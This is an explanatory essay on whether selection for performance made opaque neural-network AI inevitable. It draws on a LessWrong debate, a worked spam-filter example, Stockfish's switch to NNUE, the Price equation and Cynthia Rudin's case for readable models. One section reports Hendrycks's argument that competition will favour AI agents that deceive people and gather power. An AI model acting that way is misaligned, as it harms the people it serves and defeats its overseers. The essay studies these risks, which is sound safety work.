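# Does selection for performance make opaque AI systems inevitable?

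## What it means to call opaque AI inevitable

Most AI systems in wide use in 2026 are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer finds by training on data. These systems are opaque in the sense that their builders can print out every weight and still be unable to explain, from the system's internals, why it gives a particular output. Older symbolic systems instead store knowledge as explicit rules, definitions or logical statements that a person can read. Neural networks have displaced them in most tasks over the past few decades, largely because researchers and companies copy, fund and build on whatever performs better. People disagree about whether this selection pressure made opaque AI inevitable. The answer matters for safety because developers who cannot read a system have to judge it mostly by watching what it does.

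A short version of the disagreement began on 6 August 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) discussed an old tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, and asked where a highly capable AI would store a fact such as "tires are usually black". If programmers write such facts into the source code, the code becomes too long for anyone to understand, because there are many types of tire, some are not black, and the black ones stop looking black when muddy. If programmers leave the facts out, the code must define a learning algorithm that acquires them by itself.

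One commenter answered that inscrutability had always been inevitable, because the shape of the problem was why "fancy linear algebra" (neural networks) had beaten "fancy logic" (rules). Another person replied that methods that work better do tend to get selected, but objected to the word "inevitable". They said that if the methods that work better are the deadly ones, people should say so and agree to use ones that work worse.

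### Rules and weights on one small task

Spam filtering is simple enough to show both kinds of system in full. A symbolic filter might consist of three rules:

- If the message contains the word "click", flag it.
- If the subject line is all capitals and ends in a row of exclamation marks, flag it.
- If the message opens with "Dear Friend", flag it.

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) describes starting with rules of this sort. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives (innocent messages mistaken for spam). When a filter like this makes a mistake, anyone can find the rule responsible and change it.

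A neural network could take the same three traits as its inputs, each set to 1 if the message has the trait and 0 if it does not. Suppose it has two intermediate units, h1 and h2, and that training has left it with these numbers:

```
h1    = max(0,  1.2·click + 0.7·capitals − 0.4·friend − 0.3)
h2    = max(0, −0.8·click + 1.1·capitals + 0.9·friend − 0.2)
z     = 1.5·h1 + 1.3·h2 − 1.0
score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
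```

The last line converts z into a score between 0 and 1, and the filter flags anything above 0.5. For a message that has an ordinary subject line, opens with "Dear Friend" and contains "click", h1 = 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. The sum for h2 is −0.1, which the max turns into 0. So z = 1.5 × 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.25, and the score is about 0.44. The filter lets the message through, although two of the three written rules would have caught it.

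Without "Dear Friend" the same message scores about 0.59, and the filter flags it. The suspicious greeting makes the message look more innocent. Hardly anyone would write a filter that way, and none of the eleven numbers has a label that explains it. With only eleven numbers, a patient reader can still trace the effect to the −0.4 in the first line. The six numbers that multiply the inputs form a matrix of two rows and three columns. A large language model consists mostly of such matrices, stacked, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

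Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights of a real network. It starts from random values and a set of examples with known answers, here messages that people have marked as spam or not spam. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to update the weights repeatedly so that the average loss on the training examples falls, and then to test the result on examples not used in training. Most of the algorithms that do this rely on gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the change in the loss if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. If the message above is spam,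 its score should have been 1. Raising the 1.5 in the third line to 1.6 lifts the score from 0.44 to 0.45, so this example pushes that weight up. Other messages may push it down, and its final value is a compromise reached after many steps.

Graham's story also gives a reason to accept learned numbers. He spent about six months writing software that looked for individual features of spam, and found that the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch and that stricter filters flagged more innocent mail. Then he had a program count the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones, and compute for each word the probability that a message containing it was spam. The new filter combined the fifteen most informative words in each message. By his own count, on his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no innocent mail. It also found signals he had not thought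 of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red.

This second filter used Bayesian statistics, not a neural network, and it stayed readable because a 0.97 next to a word meant a 97% chance of spam. Graham complained that the older feature-based filters added up points that not even their developers could interpret. So whether people can read a program doesn't depend only on whether it was learned from data or written by hand.

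One man's mail in 2002 is weak evidence for a general claim, but programmers still have the same difficulty writing rules. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko et al., 2026) lists everyday tasks for which clean rules are hard to write, such as spotting the important lines in a log, repairing malformed data files and ranking search results by what the user wants. Programmers increasingly give these tasks to large language models, even though doing so costs more and makes the results less reproducible.

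### Three things that can be opaque

Someone who calls an AI system opaque may mean the learning algorithm, what the algorithm has learned, or the system's behaviour in untested situations. An argument about one of these may not apply to the others.

The learning algorithm is usually short. In *microgpt*, Karpathy (2026) fits everything needed to train and run a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, into 200 lines of Python, and says that everything else is for efficiency. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students who are taught those lines come to understand them.

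Someone can understand the lines of code that train a network without understanding what happens when a computer runs them. Stein and Raidl call this gap "learning opacity". Researchers with full access to a training run often cannot explain how the weights evolve, which Stein and Raidl attribute partly to three properties of training: small differences in the random starting values can lead to very different results, each update alters the slopes that determine the next one, and the whole process depends on the training data. One of the puzzles they list is grokking, in which a network that has long since memorised its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and it supports a fairly modest conclusion, that some of this opacity may be irreducible because removing its sources would change how these systems learn.

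When people call AI opaque, most have its learned content in mind. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) discuss networks whose knowledge sits in millions of weights, and they admit that beyond pointing to the weights and the arithmetic, they cannot say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Interpretability research, which tries to find out what a network's internals represent and do, has made progress since then, some of it unexpectedly from AI models that examine other networks. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators claimed that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could look at the raw weights of a small network and identify it as one trained to play the video game Pong. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Astra also fixed a known bug in a small language model by editing its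 weights, which raised that model's score on a maths test sixfold. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) then tried one of the examples on a model that runs on his laptop and found that it could also interpret the weights.

So an AI system may be able to interpret weights that people cannot. But the networks in these demonstrations were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and according to the Hindustan Times, a comprehensive understanding of frontier models is a long way off. Astra is also opaque, so a developer who relies on its interpretation of another network has to trust a system they cannot interpret themselves. This is a weaker position than being able to follow the other network's computation directly.

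It is possible to know a system's content without knowing how it will behave in new situations, or the reverse. Consider a program that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. A schoolchild can follow every step, but no mathematician has proved the Collatz conjecture, which is that the program stops for every starting number. The spam network has only eight possible inputs, so anyone can compute all eight scores and know its behaviour completely without knowing what h1 stands for. It flags five of the eight combinations, while the written rules flag seven. Nobody could compute every output of a model that accepts any text.

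Byrnes's question about tyres concerns what a system has learned. A short, readable learning algorithm doesn't answer it, because GPT-3 had one too. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion would accept a system whose knowledge of the world nobody can read, provided that people could read its goals.

### Four senses of "inevitable"

The word "inevitable" covers at least four claims, and a person can accept any one of them while denying the other three.

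- *Nothing else could do the task.* Any system that converses or recognises faces as well as current ones must be opaque, whoever builds it. Someone can believe this and also believe that such systems arrived by a fluke, that a single chip supplier could have prevented them, and that customers in an open market might well have gone without.
- *It follows while competition is unrestrained.* This is conditional inevitability: opaque systems win as long as developers compete freely on performance, and if the condition lapses, so does the conclusion. An economist can hold this and also think that readable systems could do the same work at a higher price, that one sufficiently large government could end the contest, and that such free competition was never likely in the first place.
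- *No single actor could prevent it.* If one laboratory abstains, others carry on. A laboratory director can be sure of this because several governments pay for rival programmes, and still doubt that the task requires opacity, that an open market would have favoured it, or that the outcome was probable even given everything known today.
- *It was likely in hindsight.* Given the chips and the data that came along, the odds favoured neural networks. A historian can put those odds at nine in ten and maintain that readable methods were workable, that competition had little to do with the result, and that one major funder could have tipped it the other way.

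With these senses in mind, the two LessWrong commenters disagree less than they seem to. The one who said yes was arguing from what the task requires, which is the first sense. That commenter also supported a permanent worldwide halt to developing such systems, which would be odd for anyone who thought people couldn't prevent them. The reply accepted that competition favours what works better, but denied that people have to let competition decide. Both could agree that opaque systems win under free competition and that people can stop that competition. They seem to differ over what people would give up by stopping it. If no readable method will ever work, as the first commenter believed, people would have to go without the capability altogether, whereas if weaker but readable methods exist, they could use those instead and accept worse performance.

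The debate has three main positions. Some people hold that opacity is conditionally inevitable, meaning that competition on performance leads to opaque systems and will keep doing so as long as it lasts. Others answer that developers chose opacity and can still reject it by preferring methods that work less well but that people can check. A third group holds that any system of comparable ability would be hard to understand, whatever it was built from. 1a3orn (2023) takes this view in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, arguing that the apparent inscrutability of these models has little or nothing to do with deep learning and that a better alternative is probably not possible.

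## The case that competition on performance leads to opaque systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) makes a detailed case for conditional inevitability as one step in a larger argument. His main conclusion is that competition among companies and armies will favour AI agents that deceive people and gather power. He also describes how competition has already shaped AI methods, claiming that the most successful ones have had fewer and fewer of the properties that help people keep a system safe, such as transparency.

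### Three conditions for selection

Hendrycks takes his framework from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too. As long as all three hold, the population changes. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and wrote that a population would evolve even if inheritance were cultural. So the principles can apply to methods of building programs, provided that people copy those methods from one another.

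AI methods meet the conditions fairly easily:

- *Variation.* Researchers have built systems from written rules, from statistics, from many designs of neural network, and from mixtures of these.
- *Retention*, which is Hendrycks's word for inheritance. Even a laboratory that trains a new model from scratch reuses the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, so the new model resembles the old one.
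- *Differential fitness.* Hendrycks defines the fitness of an AI system as the degree to which it propagates. Suppliers keep improving a product that sells, and competitors imitate it, so accurate and efficient methods turn up more often in the next round.

Hendrycks writes mostly about future AI agents, and he admits that much of what he says about them is speculation. It is easier to check whether methods meet the three conditions, because researchers publish their methods and cite the work they build on.

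The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith notes in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* that a later version of Lewontin's summary is best read as a conditional, meaning that if the three conditions hold, change follows. The conditions don't determine which trait will spread, so Hendrycks still needs a reason to think that people will adopt the opaque methods.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

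Hendrycks argues from the history of computer chess. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching more than 200 million moves a second. Hendrycks describes Deep Blue as transparent, because people could inspect and explain its rules, and modular, because separate components did separate jobs. He also says that mathematical theory guaranteed its correctness. AlphaZero, which followed twenty years later, was a neural network that started with only the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself. The same algorithm could also learn Go. Hendrycks says that AlphaZero could easily have beaten Deep Blue, and that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) gained this strength and versatility by giving up transparency, modularity and mathematical guarantees.

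He sees the same trade-off throughout the field. Developers first wrote rules. Later they specified only the features, the traits of the input that a program should use, and then they let programs learn those too. Most recently they have let programs learn from unlabelled data. At each step people had less oversight of what the program did.

Hendrycks also says that developers have "voluntarily given up this control" because they were competing to build the most impressive models. Voluntary choice is compatible with natural selection, since each developer can be free to choose while the incentives make the overall result predictable. People decide which methods to copy, which makes the process more like the domestication of animals than like evolution in the wild. Hendrycks allows that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition and so thwart selection. His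 claim is therefore conditional on the absence of such coordination, and someone who wants to refuse opaque AI could accept nearly all of it.

The comparison between the two chess programs is weak evidence, though. They ran on hardware from different decades and differed in almost every part of their design, so AlphaZero's greater strength doesn't show how much its designers gained by giving up readable rules. Deep Blue was also transparent in 1997 only in the sense that people could read its rules. Its play was already unpredictable, because nobody could have followed the 200 million moves it considered each second.

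### Sutton's explanation of why learning wins

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), offers a general explanation for this history in his widely cited essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially, while researchers plan as though it were constant. Within a single project, the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the subject. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

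Suppose that expert knowledge gives a program a 20-point head start on some test, and that a learning method gains 5 points whenever computation doubles. The learning method catches up after four doublings. A researcher who compares the two methods after one doubling will sensibly choose expert knowledge, but a few years later the learning method will score higher.

Sutton gives four examples. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go two decades later, with the help of learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Deep learning later beat those earlier statistical methods. In computer vision, researchers discarded hand-designed detectors of edges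 and shapes.

Sutton's essay is about performance, but its advice also affects how readable AI systems are. He calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to build in only the methods that can discover and capture that complexity. If they follow this advice, everything the system knows about the world ends up in its weights, including Byrnes's fact about tyres.

Sutton's lesson doesn't by itself imply that systems will be opaque. His chess example, Deep Blue, is also Hendrycks's example of the transparent era. Sutton names two techniques that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, and a program can search with rules that people wrote and can read. So the falling cost of computation favours opaque systems only where learning beats search with written rules. Sutton also chose his four examples to make a point, and didn't survey the field for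 cases where built-in knowledge lasted. His account of vision includes one such case, since he says that modern networks keep convolution (applying the same small pattern detector across the whole image), which people designed.

### The argument from the shape of the problem

The LessWrong commenter who thought inscrutability was inevitable tried to derive it from what intelligence requires. Images and sounds reach a computer as large collections of numbers. To interpret them, a system must weigh many pieces of evidence in complex ways. It then outputs a probability distribution. A speech recogniser, for example, might assign a high probability to one word and a lower probability to another. The commenter inferred that any such system will be very like a giant matrix, or in practice many smaller matrices with non-linear steps between them.

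If this argument works, it explains why competition kept producing the same winner. But each of its premises needs some qualification.

Every computer program takes numbers as input, but those numbers differ in how much they mean individually. A line on a tax return has a meaning that a rule can refer to, whereas the brightness of a single pixel tells you almost nothing about whether the picture contains a cat. The premise is therefore strong for sight and hearing but weaker for law or accounting, where much of the input arrives already divided into meaningful parts.

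Weighing evidence does lead naturally to matrices, as the small spam network showed. But Graham's second filter also weighed evidence, and it stayed readable. The network was harder to read because nobody has a name for what h1 and h2 stand for. The commenter's argument therefore requires "in complex ways" to mean so complex that nobody could name the steps in between. The main support for this is that rule-based systems fell behind in the 1990s and have lost on nearly every benchmark since, which is decent evidence about the methods people have tried so far.

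The premise about probabilities adds the least to the argument. A chess program has to produce a move, and a theorem prover a proof, rather than a probability. Outputting a probability also doesn't necessarily make a system harder to read, and Graham's filter is again an example.

A system can be a matrix without being opaque. A table of distances between cities is a matrix, and its labelled rows and columns make it easy to use. The argument gives a good reason to expect that systems which see and hear will be numerical. To show that they will also be opaque, it needs the further premises that they will contain a great many numbers and that most of those numbers will be unlabelled.

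### How a small advantage takes over a field

Suppose that there is some reason why opaque methods perform better. How large must the advantage be? The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the share of a field that uses opaque methods divided by the share that doesn't. In each round, selection multiplies the odds by the relative fitness of the opaque methods:

```
odds after t rounds = starting odds × (relative fitness)^t
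```

Suppose opaque methods start with 10% of the field, or odds of 1 to 9, and researchers adopt them at a rate 10% higher than readable ones, giving them a relative fitness of 1.1.

| Rounds | Odds | Share of opaque methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 23 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 46 | 8.9 | 90% |
| 60 | 33.8 | 97% |

If opaque methods had an advantage of only 1%, they would need about 221 rounds to grow from 10% of the field to 50%. If researchers took them up twice as readily as other methods, they would need just over three. Growing from 50% to 90% would take as long again, because each step multiplies the odds by nine. Lewontin gives a biological example of similarly fast selection. In the evening primrose, pollen with one version of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1, which would cut the frequency of the weaker version tenfold in 2.3 generations if nothing opposed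 it.

The calculation also holds when the methods don't compete for anything scarce. Lewontin points out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use if one strain divides faster. Similarly, suppose the use of readable methods grows by 10% per round and the use of opaque methods by 21%, which again gives a relative fitness of 1.1. After 46 rounds, readable methods would be used about 80 times as much as at the start, but their share of the field would have fallen from 90% to 10%. This suggests that ending the rivalry between laboratories wouldn't be enough to protect that share, and that someone would have to change how fast people take up each kind of method.

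The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, but Lewontin thought that in nature fitness commonly depends on the make-up of the population. A method may become more attractive as it spreads, for instance because chip makers design for it. It may also lose its advantage once it has filled the uses that suit it best, in which case both kinds can survive. Selection can also act on two levels at once. Lewontin describes a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus* that spreads within cells but kills any fungus that carries only the mutant form, so neither form takes over.

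### The Price equation

The table also treats each method as fixed, although people keep changing their methods. The Price equation, devised by the geneticist George Price, covers both kinds of change. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies it to songs that people pass on to one another, and gives a version that can be written like this:

```
w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)
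```

Here z can be a method's readability, scored from 0 to 1, and w is its fitness. A bar means an average over the field, and Δ means the change from one round to the next. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and readability, which is negative if methods that spread faster tend to be less readable. E(w · Δz), which biologists call the transmission term, is the average change in readability within each line of methods, weighted by fitness.

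Price (1995) illustrated selection with flasks of solution. If someone pours a lot from the concentrated flasks and a little from the weak ones, the average concentration will usually be higher in the receiving beakers than in the flasks. The contents of a beaker might also differ from those of the flask they came from, and Price's equation has a separate term for that change.

In the earlier example, opaque and readable methods at one point each have half the field. If the readable methods score 0.9 for readability and neural networks score 0.1, the average is 0.5. Average fitness is 1.05, and the covariance between fitness and readability is −0.02. If neither kind's score changes, average readability falls by 0.02 / 1.05, or about 0.019, in one round.

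If interpretability research raises the networks' score from 0.10 to 0.14 during the same round, the transmission term is 0.5 × 1.1 × 0.04 = 0.022. This slightly more than cancels the selection term, so average readability rises by 0.002 even though the less readable method has become more common.

Once networks make up 99% of the field, little variation between networks and rules remains for selection to act on, and the covariance shrinks to about −0.0008. From then on, the readability of AI depends almost entirely on changes within networks. Selection among network designs continues, and it could work against the more readable ones if they performed worse. But a technique that helps people understand a finished network without altering it needn't reduce performance.

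Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the formal basis for the three conditions, but it provides weaker support for the claim that opacity wins. *Price's equation made clear* stresses that the equation doesn't assume whether selection or transmission is larger. The equation also doesn't fix the sign of the covariance, which has to be measured. It can't predict the next round because the covariance may have changed by then, which is why some critics consider it trivial. Here it is useful as a form of bookkeeping. *The Price Equation Program* shows that the total change equals the covariance only if the values within each line stay the same. Anyone who infers from selection alone that AI will keep getting less readable is therefore assuming that interpretability research will achieve nothing.

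### Stockfish, where the selection is explicit

In most of AI, nobody can say exactly why one method spread and another didn't. The free chess engine Stockfish is an exception, because its volunteer developers select changes by having the new version play the old one. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a proposed change first has to succeed in fast games, in which each side has ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and then in games six times as long. The computers keep playing until the statistics favour one of two hypotheses about the change in strength. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses for the fast games as a gain of 0 or of 2 Elo, the chess rating scale on which a player 100 points ahead scores about 64%. Changes that simplify the code face an easier test, with hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25 Elo.

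Until 2020 the chess engine Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts had written from familiar chess concepts, such as king safety, and a search routine used these values to choose a move. On 6 August 2020 the developers added an alternative to the formula, a small neural network called an NNUE, a type that programmers had first used for shogi, or Japanese chess. The network took in basic facts about the position and had learned from the engine's evaluations of millions of positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version with the network gained 92.8 Elo in a test of 60,000 games, winning 24,193, losing 8,543 and drawing the rest. In a second test, of 40,000 longer games, it gained 89.5 Elo.

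This is much cleaner evidence than the comparison of Deep Blue with AlphaZero, because both versions used the same kind of search and differed mainly in how they judged positions. An engine using the network typically examines about half as many positions per second, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation. The version with the network still won, because it judged each position well enough to more than make up for the lower speed.

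Stockfish 12, released the following month, used the network by default. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers reported an estimated gain of about 130 Elo points over the previous release. The written formula remained in use for a while. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the developers had found that they could gain another 20 Elo by using the network for fairly balanced positions and the faster formula for the rest.

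On 11 July 2023 the developers removed the formula. Their note, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, reports three tests of 100,000 games each. The engine got slightly weaker in all three, by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo. A change with those results would probably fail even the easier test for simplifications. The developers made it anyway, because the formula took up roughly a quarter of the code and they no longer thought it worth maintaining. They gave up a little playing strength for simpler code, and the code they deleted was the part of the evaluation that people could read.

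According to the documentation, the written formula was by then about 250 Elo weaker than the network. That gap overstates the disadvantage of written rules, because the developers had frozen the formula in 2020 while they kept improving the network. The original gain of about 90 Elo is a fairer measure, because at that point the developers had been continuously improving the formula and the network was new.

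Some users objected. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one argued that the formula's elements matched concepts in traditional strategy books, so comparing its evaluations with the network's helped people understand the network's evaluations. He maintained ShashChess, an engine derived from Stockfish, and said he would keep the formula there for educational use. Another participant replied that nobody would criticise him for that, but that it wasn't Stockfish's goal. Both projects had access to the same code, but they kept different parts of it because they had different goals.

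Later versions of Stockfish also complicate Sutton's lesson. According to the 2023 note, the old formula had not yielded useful ideas for new network inputs. Yet Stockfish 18 gave its network additional inputs describing which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. These releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo over their predecessors, though both included other improvements. People still choose chess concepts for the program to use, and this still helps, but they don't specify how much each concept should count.

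Chess makes selection for performance unusually easy. Every game has a definite result, and volunteers' computers can play 100,000 of them to detect a difference of two points. Hardly any other use of AI has such an exact measure of performance, so selection pressure is probably less consistent elsewhere.

### Selection for performance and selection of opacity

Nothing in Stockfish's tests rewards a program for being hard to read. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober draws a distinction that fits this situation in a passage from *The Nature of Selection* (1984), quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Does teleology hang on in Venice*. There is selection *for* a property when having it causes success in survival and reproduction, and selection *of* a kind of object when the process merely makes that kind more common.

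Sober explained the difference with a child's toy that sorts objects by letting some through holes. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, which Sober quotes in a reply to him, some marbles are round and some are square, the holes are round, and all the round marbles happen to be red. Only red marbles get through, but the toy sorts them by shape. We can tell because a round green marble would also get through.

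Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later disputed how biologists use this distinction, and Sober answered them in 2010. The distinction is easier to apply to Stockfish than to wild animals, because people wrote Stockfish's tests and anyone can look up what they measure. The developers selected for playing strength, and opacity was a side effect. A readable formula that won as many games as the network would have passed the same tests.

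A trait that comes along with the selected one may be tied to it loosely or firmly. Red paint has no connection with roundness, so a toymaker who wants round green marbles only needs green paint. But suppose all the marbles are glass and the holes let only small ones through. Then every marble that gets through will also be light. The toy still doesn't select for lightness, but nobody can get a small, heavy marble without changing the material. *From Toys to Games* notes a similar link in biology, where two traits can evolve together although only one of them helps the organism.

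Competition on performance leads to opaque systems only for as long as the best-performing methods are opaque. If opacity merely happens to accompany high performance, developers would have no performance reason to reject a readable method that works as well, though someone would still have to find one. If high performance requires opacity, a readable method will lose every contest that counts only performance, and developers will use it only if they also count readability. Measured performance gaps between readable and opaque models are evidence about which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may well differ from one task to another.

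## The case that opacity was chosen and can still be refused

Those who think developers chose opaque AI, and can still refuse it, point out that people decide how competing methods are judged. Selection pressure describes what people have preferred so far, and they can prefer something else. The maintainer of ShashChess did so when he kept the formula that Stockfish had dropped. If the strongest method carries an unacceptable risk, a weaker one can be the better choice.

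### When the weaker method wins

Comparing expected values makes the argument more precise. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that an opaque system would bring benefits worth 100 units, that a readable system for the same job would bring 60, and that a disaster would do 10,000 units of harm. If the readable system has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, its expected value is 60 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 50. The opaque system's expected value depends on its own chance of causing a disaster.

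| Chance of disaster with the opaque system | Opaque system | Readable system | Build neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 3% | −200 | 50 | 0 |

The weaker method wins once the opaque system's chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%, even though it gives up 40% of the benefit. With p for the opaque system's chance of disaster and q for the readable system's, the general condition is:

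```
p − q  >  (benefit given up) / (cost of disaster)
```

Here the right-hand side is 40 / 10,000, or 0.4 percentage points. The condition concerns the difference between two risks, so a readable system that is just as dangerous as the opaque one does not meet it. If a disaster destroyed a million units of value, a gap of only 0.004 percentage points would favour the readable system over the opaque one. But the readable system would then have an expected value of −940, and the best choice would be to build neither.

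Nobody knows p for a real system, and opacity makes it harder to estimate, because developers who can't read a system have to rely on tests. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than 0.5% of independent trials, testers would need about 600 trials without a failure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help, which might suggest that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is a little too generous, since a car that failed exactly that often on average would still have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. The paper adds that the estimate may stop being valid if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

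Someone can accept this argument without being especially cautious. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He was comparing it with AI built using existing techniques, which he thought was nearly certain to kill everyone. The table's comparison also depends on the alternative, because the zero in its last column assumes that if one developer builds neither system, no competitor builds the dangerous one.

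### Restricting how people build a system

Byrnes started the 2025 discussion because he couldn't tell what Yudkowsky wanted instead of neural networks. He was puzzled by a 2022 tweet about inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers, and had the impression that Yudkowsky regarded these unreadable parameters as a bad decision rather than an inevitability. Yudkowsky has also praised people who try to read finished networks, such as the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, whom he commends in *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A* for "taking a microscope to these giant inscrutable matrices".

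One participant in the discussion offered a rule of thumb that would explain the tweet. People who want a complex artefact to be secure restrict the methods they use to build it, rather than building it by arbitrary methods and trying to secure it afterwards. Proving that a program is secure can be fairly easy if its programmers wrote it in a suitable formal language with that proof in mind. Proving even modest things about a compiled program downloaded from the internet is much harder. On this view, a network of 175 billion weights resembles the downloaded program.

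The participant illustrated the point with the Collatz conjecture. Compare the Collatz program with a simple countdown:

```
Loop A (Collatz)                 Loop B (countdown)
while n > 1:                     while n > 0:
    if n is even: n = n / 2          do some work
    otherwise:    n = 3n + 1         n = n − 1
```

Loop B always stops, as long as each piece of work finishes and doesn't change n, because n falls by one each time round. Nobody has proved that loop A always stops. If a programming language allows only loops with this kind of countdown, every program written in it stops, and nobody has to check the programs one by one. But the restriction also excludes some useful programs that would have stopped without an obvious countdown.

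Another participant objected that the example was sloppy, since mathematicians can prove a good deal about the Collatz program. They have proved that, for any sufficiently large n, at least n^0.84 of the numbers up to n eventually reach 1. Someone else pointed out that computers have confirmed the conjecture for every starting number up to 2^71. That includes every 64-bit starting number, as long as the program has room for the larger numbers it reaches. The person who gave the example accepted the correction and restated the point as a claim that proofs about simple systems often take far more effort than outsiders expect. This version still supports the rule of thumb.

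The rule doesn't specify what AI developers should restrict. If programmers can't write down everything about tyres, some part of the system has to learn it. One commenter suggested that people might once have hoped for a learning algorithm that stored concepts in a known format, so researchers would understand what each concept did even if there were a billion. Another imagined separate modules for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a goal that people had written and could prove theorems about. Large language models ended both hopes, because a single network mixes knowledge and decision-making and has no labelled place for either.

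Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, suspects that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He doubts that starting from a short algorithm would make the result any safer. He thinks people have to design safety into the algorithm, above all by choosing a safe objective. His argument, which he calls intuitive speculation, is consistent with the rule of thumb, because the rule recommends restrictions that guarantee something, and keeping the algorithm short guarantees very little.

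The participant who proposed the rule would apply it by writing as much of a system as possible in ordinary code and keeping the neural components small and bounded. The plan aims for useful systems that stay below superhuman ability. Its main weakness, which the participant concedes, is that no theory predicts which tasks ordinary code can handle. For example, nobody can explain in general terms why recognising dogs is easy for a network but very hard to program by hand. A critic objected that developers often give up legibility to gain capability and would still do so under this plan. The reply was that accepting capabilities nobody can read is a political choice, which governments would have to deal with.

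### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, Cynthia Rudin of Duke University makes the narrower argument that people should use readable models for decisions such as whether to grant bail, approve a loan or take a biopsy. She considers explaining an opaque model afterwards a poor substitute.

Her first reason is that people can find mistakes in a model they can read. Early in her career she worked with Con Edison, New York's power company, to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, as about 1% of those in Manhattan did each year. The data included accounting records from the 1890s. Her team gave the company a small model that relied partly on the number of neutral cables. The company's engineers said that neutral cables did not belong in the model, and they were right, because the database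 had a flaw. If the model had been opaque, the engineers would have had nothing to object to until its predictions went wrong.

Around 2017, researchers began to build methods that approximate an opaque model with something simpler, or that identify which inputs mattered for a particular prediction. Rudin also argues that these explanations must sometimes be wrong, because if they were always right, people could use them instead of the opaque model. Suppose a simple set of rules agrees with a bank's opaque model on 95% of loan applications. For the other 5%, the rules disagree with the model, so they can't be the reason for the bank's decision, and an applicant can't tell which group they are in.

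This argument works well against explanations that imitate the whole model, but less well against exact statements about a single case. The small spam network described earlier would have flagged the message if it had lacked "Dear Friend". Anyone can check that statement by running the network twice, and it doesn't replace the network. But the sender can't learn from it why the greeting should count in a message's favour, or whether the filter treats other messages sensibly. Someone refused bail could reasonably want to know the same things about the model used in their case.

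Rudin's own group built a neural network for reading mammograms that has to support its output by matching parts of the image to parts of earlier images. She reports that this requirement did not reduce accuracy. A radiologist can check whether the matched patches of tissue look alike, but can't follow how the network matched them, because the match still comes from its weights. The model is therefore more transparent than an ordinary network but less transparent than Graham's word probabilities.

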